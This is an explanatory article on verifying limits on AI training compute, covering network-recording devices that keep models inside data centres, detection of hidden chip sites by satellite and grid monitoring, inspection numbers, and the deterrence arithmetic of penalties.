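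Passive splitters in the optical cables let each side watch what the other's equipment sends, so neither has to trust the other's processors. So far the design exists only as a software simulation, which handled about 39 megabits per second. A single data-centre link can carry 100 gigabits per second, roughly 2,500 times as much. Cankaya and colleagues expect that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months.

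The device is meant to make a hidden training run useless by keeping the finished model inside the building. It wouldn't count operations or stop the run. The protection is imperfect because inexact replay leaves some room to hide data in a model's answers. In the researchers' worst case, a site with 200,000 chips could leak a one-terabyte model in under three days. Exact replay would prevent most of this leakage.

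### Finding undeclared sites

All these checks require the verifier to know where the chips are. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI's estimates that manufacturers have produced 20.2 million advanced AI chips, of which 15.7 million can be traced to a company. They estimate that investigators could probably trace most of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. At 40% utilisation, a million chips as fast as the H100 could perform 10^25 FLOP in about seven hours.

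Satellites can find large data centres without the host country's help, mainly by their cooling equipment. The table follows Koopmanschap and Barten, with running times at 40% utilisation added:

| Site size | Power for the chips | Cooling visible from above | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100s | 10 MW | Large cooling towers, unusual on a building that size | 3 days |
| 1,000 H100s | 1 MW | Chillers like those on hospitals and hotels | 29 days |
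| 100 H100s | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air conditioning on a 12-metre container | 9.5 months |

One assessment is that detection is mostly reliable for sites with at least about 10,000 H100s if nobody is hiding them, and much harder for smaller sites. Under the same assessment, deliberately concealed sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s might go undetected.

Parshall looked for much smaller sites in the electricity grid, starting with 16 H100s, the size at which monitoring would begin under Scher and colleagues' draft treaty. With cooling, such a site draws about 26 kilowatts, as much as 20 American households. The study combines a government survey of commercial buildings, meter records from individual buildings, a model of the national building stock and measurements from the Caltech campus.

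A 16-chip site with its own meter would stand out. Only about 943,000 of the 5.9 million US commercial buildings average more than 25 kilowatts. Most of those use far less at night, while AI chips run around the clock. Among 796 measured buildings that averaged at least 50 kilowatts, only six had a typical monthly average above 90% of their peak. Utilities have found similar loads before. In British Columbia, BC Hydro compared readings from different points on its network to locate cannabis growers who were stealing electricity, and cut the theft by more than 80%. Parshall estimates that those sites drew 20 to 40 kilowatts each.

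If the chips share a meter with a much larger customer, grid data can only narrow down where to look, and inspectors have to visit. Parshall counts about 235,000 places that could host a 16-chip site in this way and calculates how many random inspections would give a 95% chance of finding at least one site within two years. The row for 10^24 FLOP extends the same calculation:

| Total training | 16-chip sites needed | Inspections a year |
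|---|---|---|
| 10^27 FLOP | 1,313 | 267 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 131 | 2,649 |
| 10^25 FLOP | 13 | 24,112 |
| 10^24 FLOP | 2 | about 91,000 |

The US workplace safety agency carries out about 30,000 inspections a year. By that standard, searching for runs of 10^26 FLOP looks manageable, but searching for the smallest run that Scher and colleagues would ban does not. The estimates also assume that an inspector who visits the right building always finds the chips.

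The method's main gap is off-grid power, which Parshall leaves for later work. A site with its own generators wouldn't appear in a utility's records. The method also needs honest data from the utility. A government can demand this from utilities in its own country but can't count on getting it from a rival state.

### How ready the checks are

Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into keeping monitored sites within the rules, tracking new chips, and finding hidden ones. They think the first two are feasible at present, because inspectors can shut down a monitored site as a last resort and only a few companies make the essential parts of advanced chips. They expect finding hidden chips to fail first as the limit falls. This task also gets less attention in the eight proposals they compared.

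| Check | Task | Evidence so far | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power metering | Monitored sites | Tests on single A100s, simulated sites | A trial at a real site, a way to check clock speed |
| Replay | Monitored sites | One small model, replayable to the last bit | Normal training speed |
| Network recording | Monitored sites | Software simulation | Working hardware |
| On-site inspection | All three | Long use in export control | Staff and access |
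| Grid monitoring | Hidden sites | Building data, utilities' searches for theft | A trial with AI chips, off-grid sites |

Inspections are the most mature of these checks. Avellar and Grunewald rate them highly effective but invasive and expensive, and would reserve them for risky exports. Because the Super Micro case involved replica servers, they advise inspectors to test whether the equipment works. They rate video tours, which are cheaper, as only medium because an operator could stage or fake them. A newer idea is to ask an owner at short notice to return a randomly chosen chip, which the owner would find difficult if someone had already smuggled it abroad.

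### Detection and prevention

Outside checks can catch cases that chip licences and cloud quotas miss, such as older or undeclared chips. They can also expose false totals in a meter or billing record. None of them stops a computation, and Avellar and Grunewald say the same of their own methods, which need investigators and penalties to back them up.

The size of the penalty depends on when detection comes. By the rule that Parshall uses, an operator will cheat only if

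chance of detection < gain / (gain + penalty)

If the chance of detection is 95%, a penalty of just over 5% of the gain is enough to deter cheating. This holds only if an operator who gets caught gains nothing. If the operator has already finished the model and copied it, the gain remains, and the penalty has to be about 105% of it, 20 times as much. Shavit points out that people can copy a finished model without leaving any trace.

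Early detection can still prevent a violation if someone has the authority to act on it. If an operator were training towards 10^24 FLOP on 1,000 H100s, an alarm on the first day would give inspectors four weeks to investigate and cut the power. With 10,000 H100s, they would have two days.
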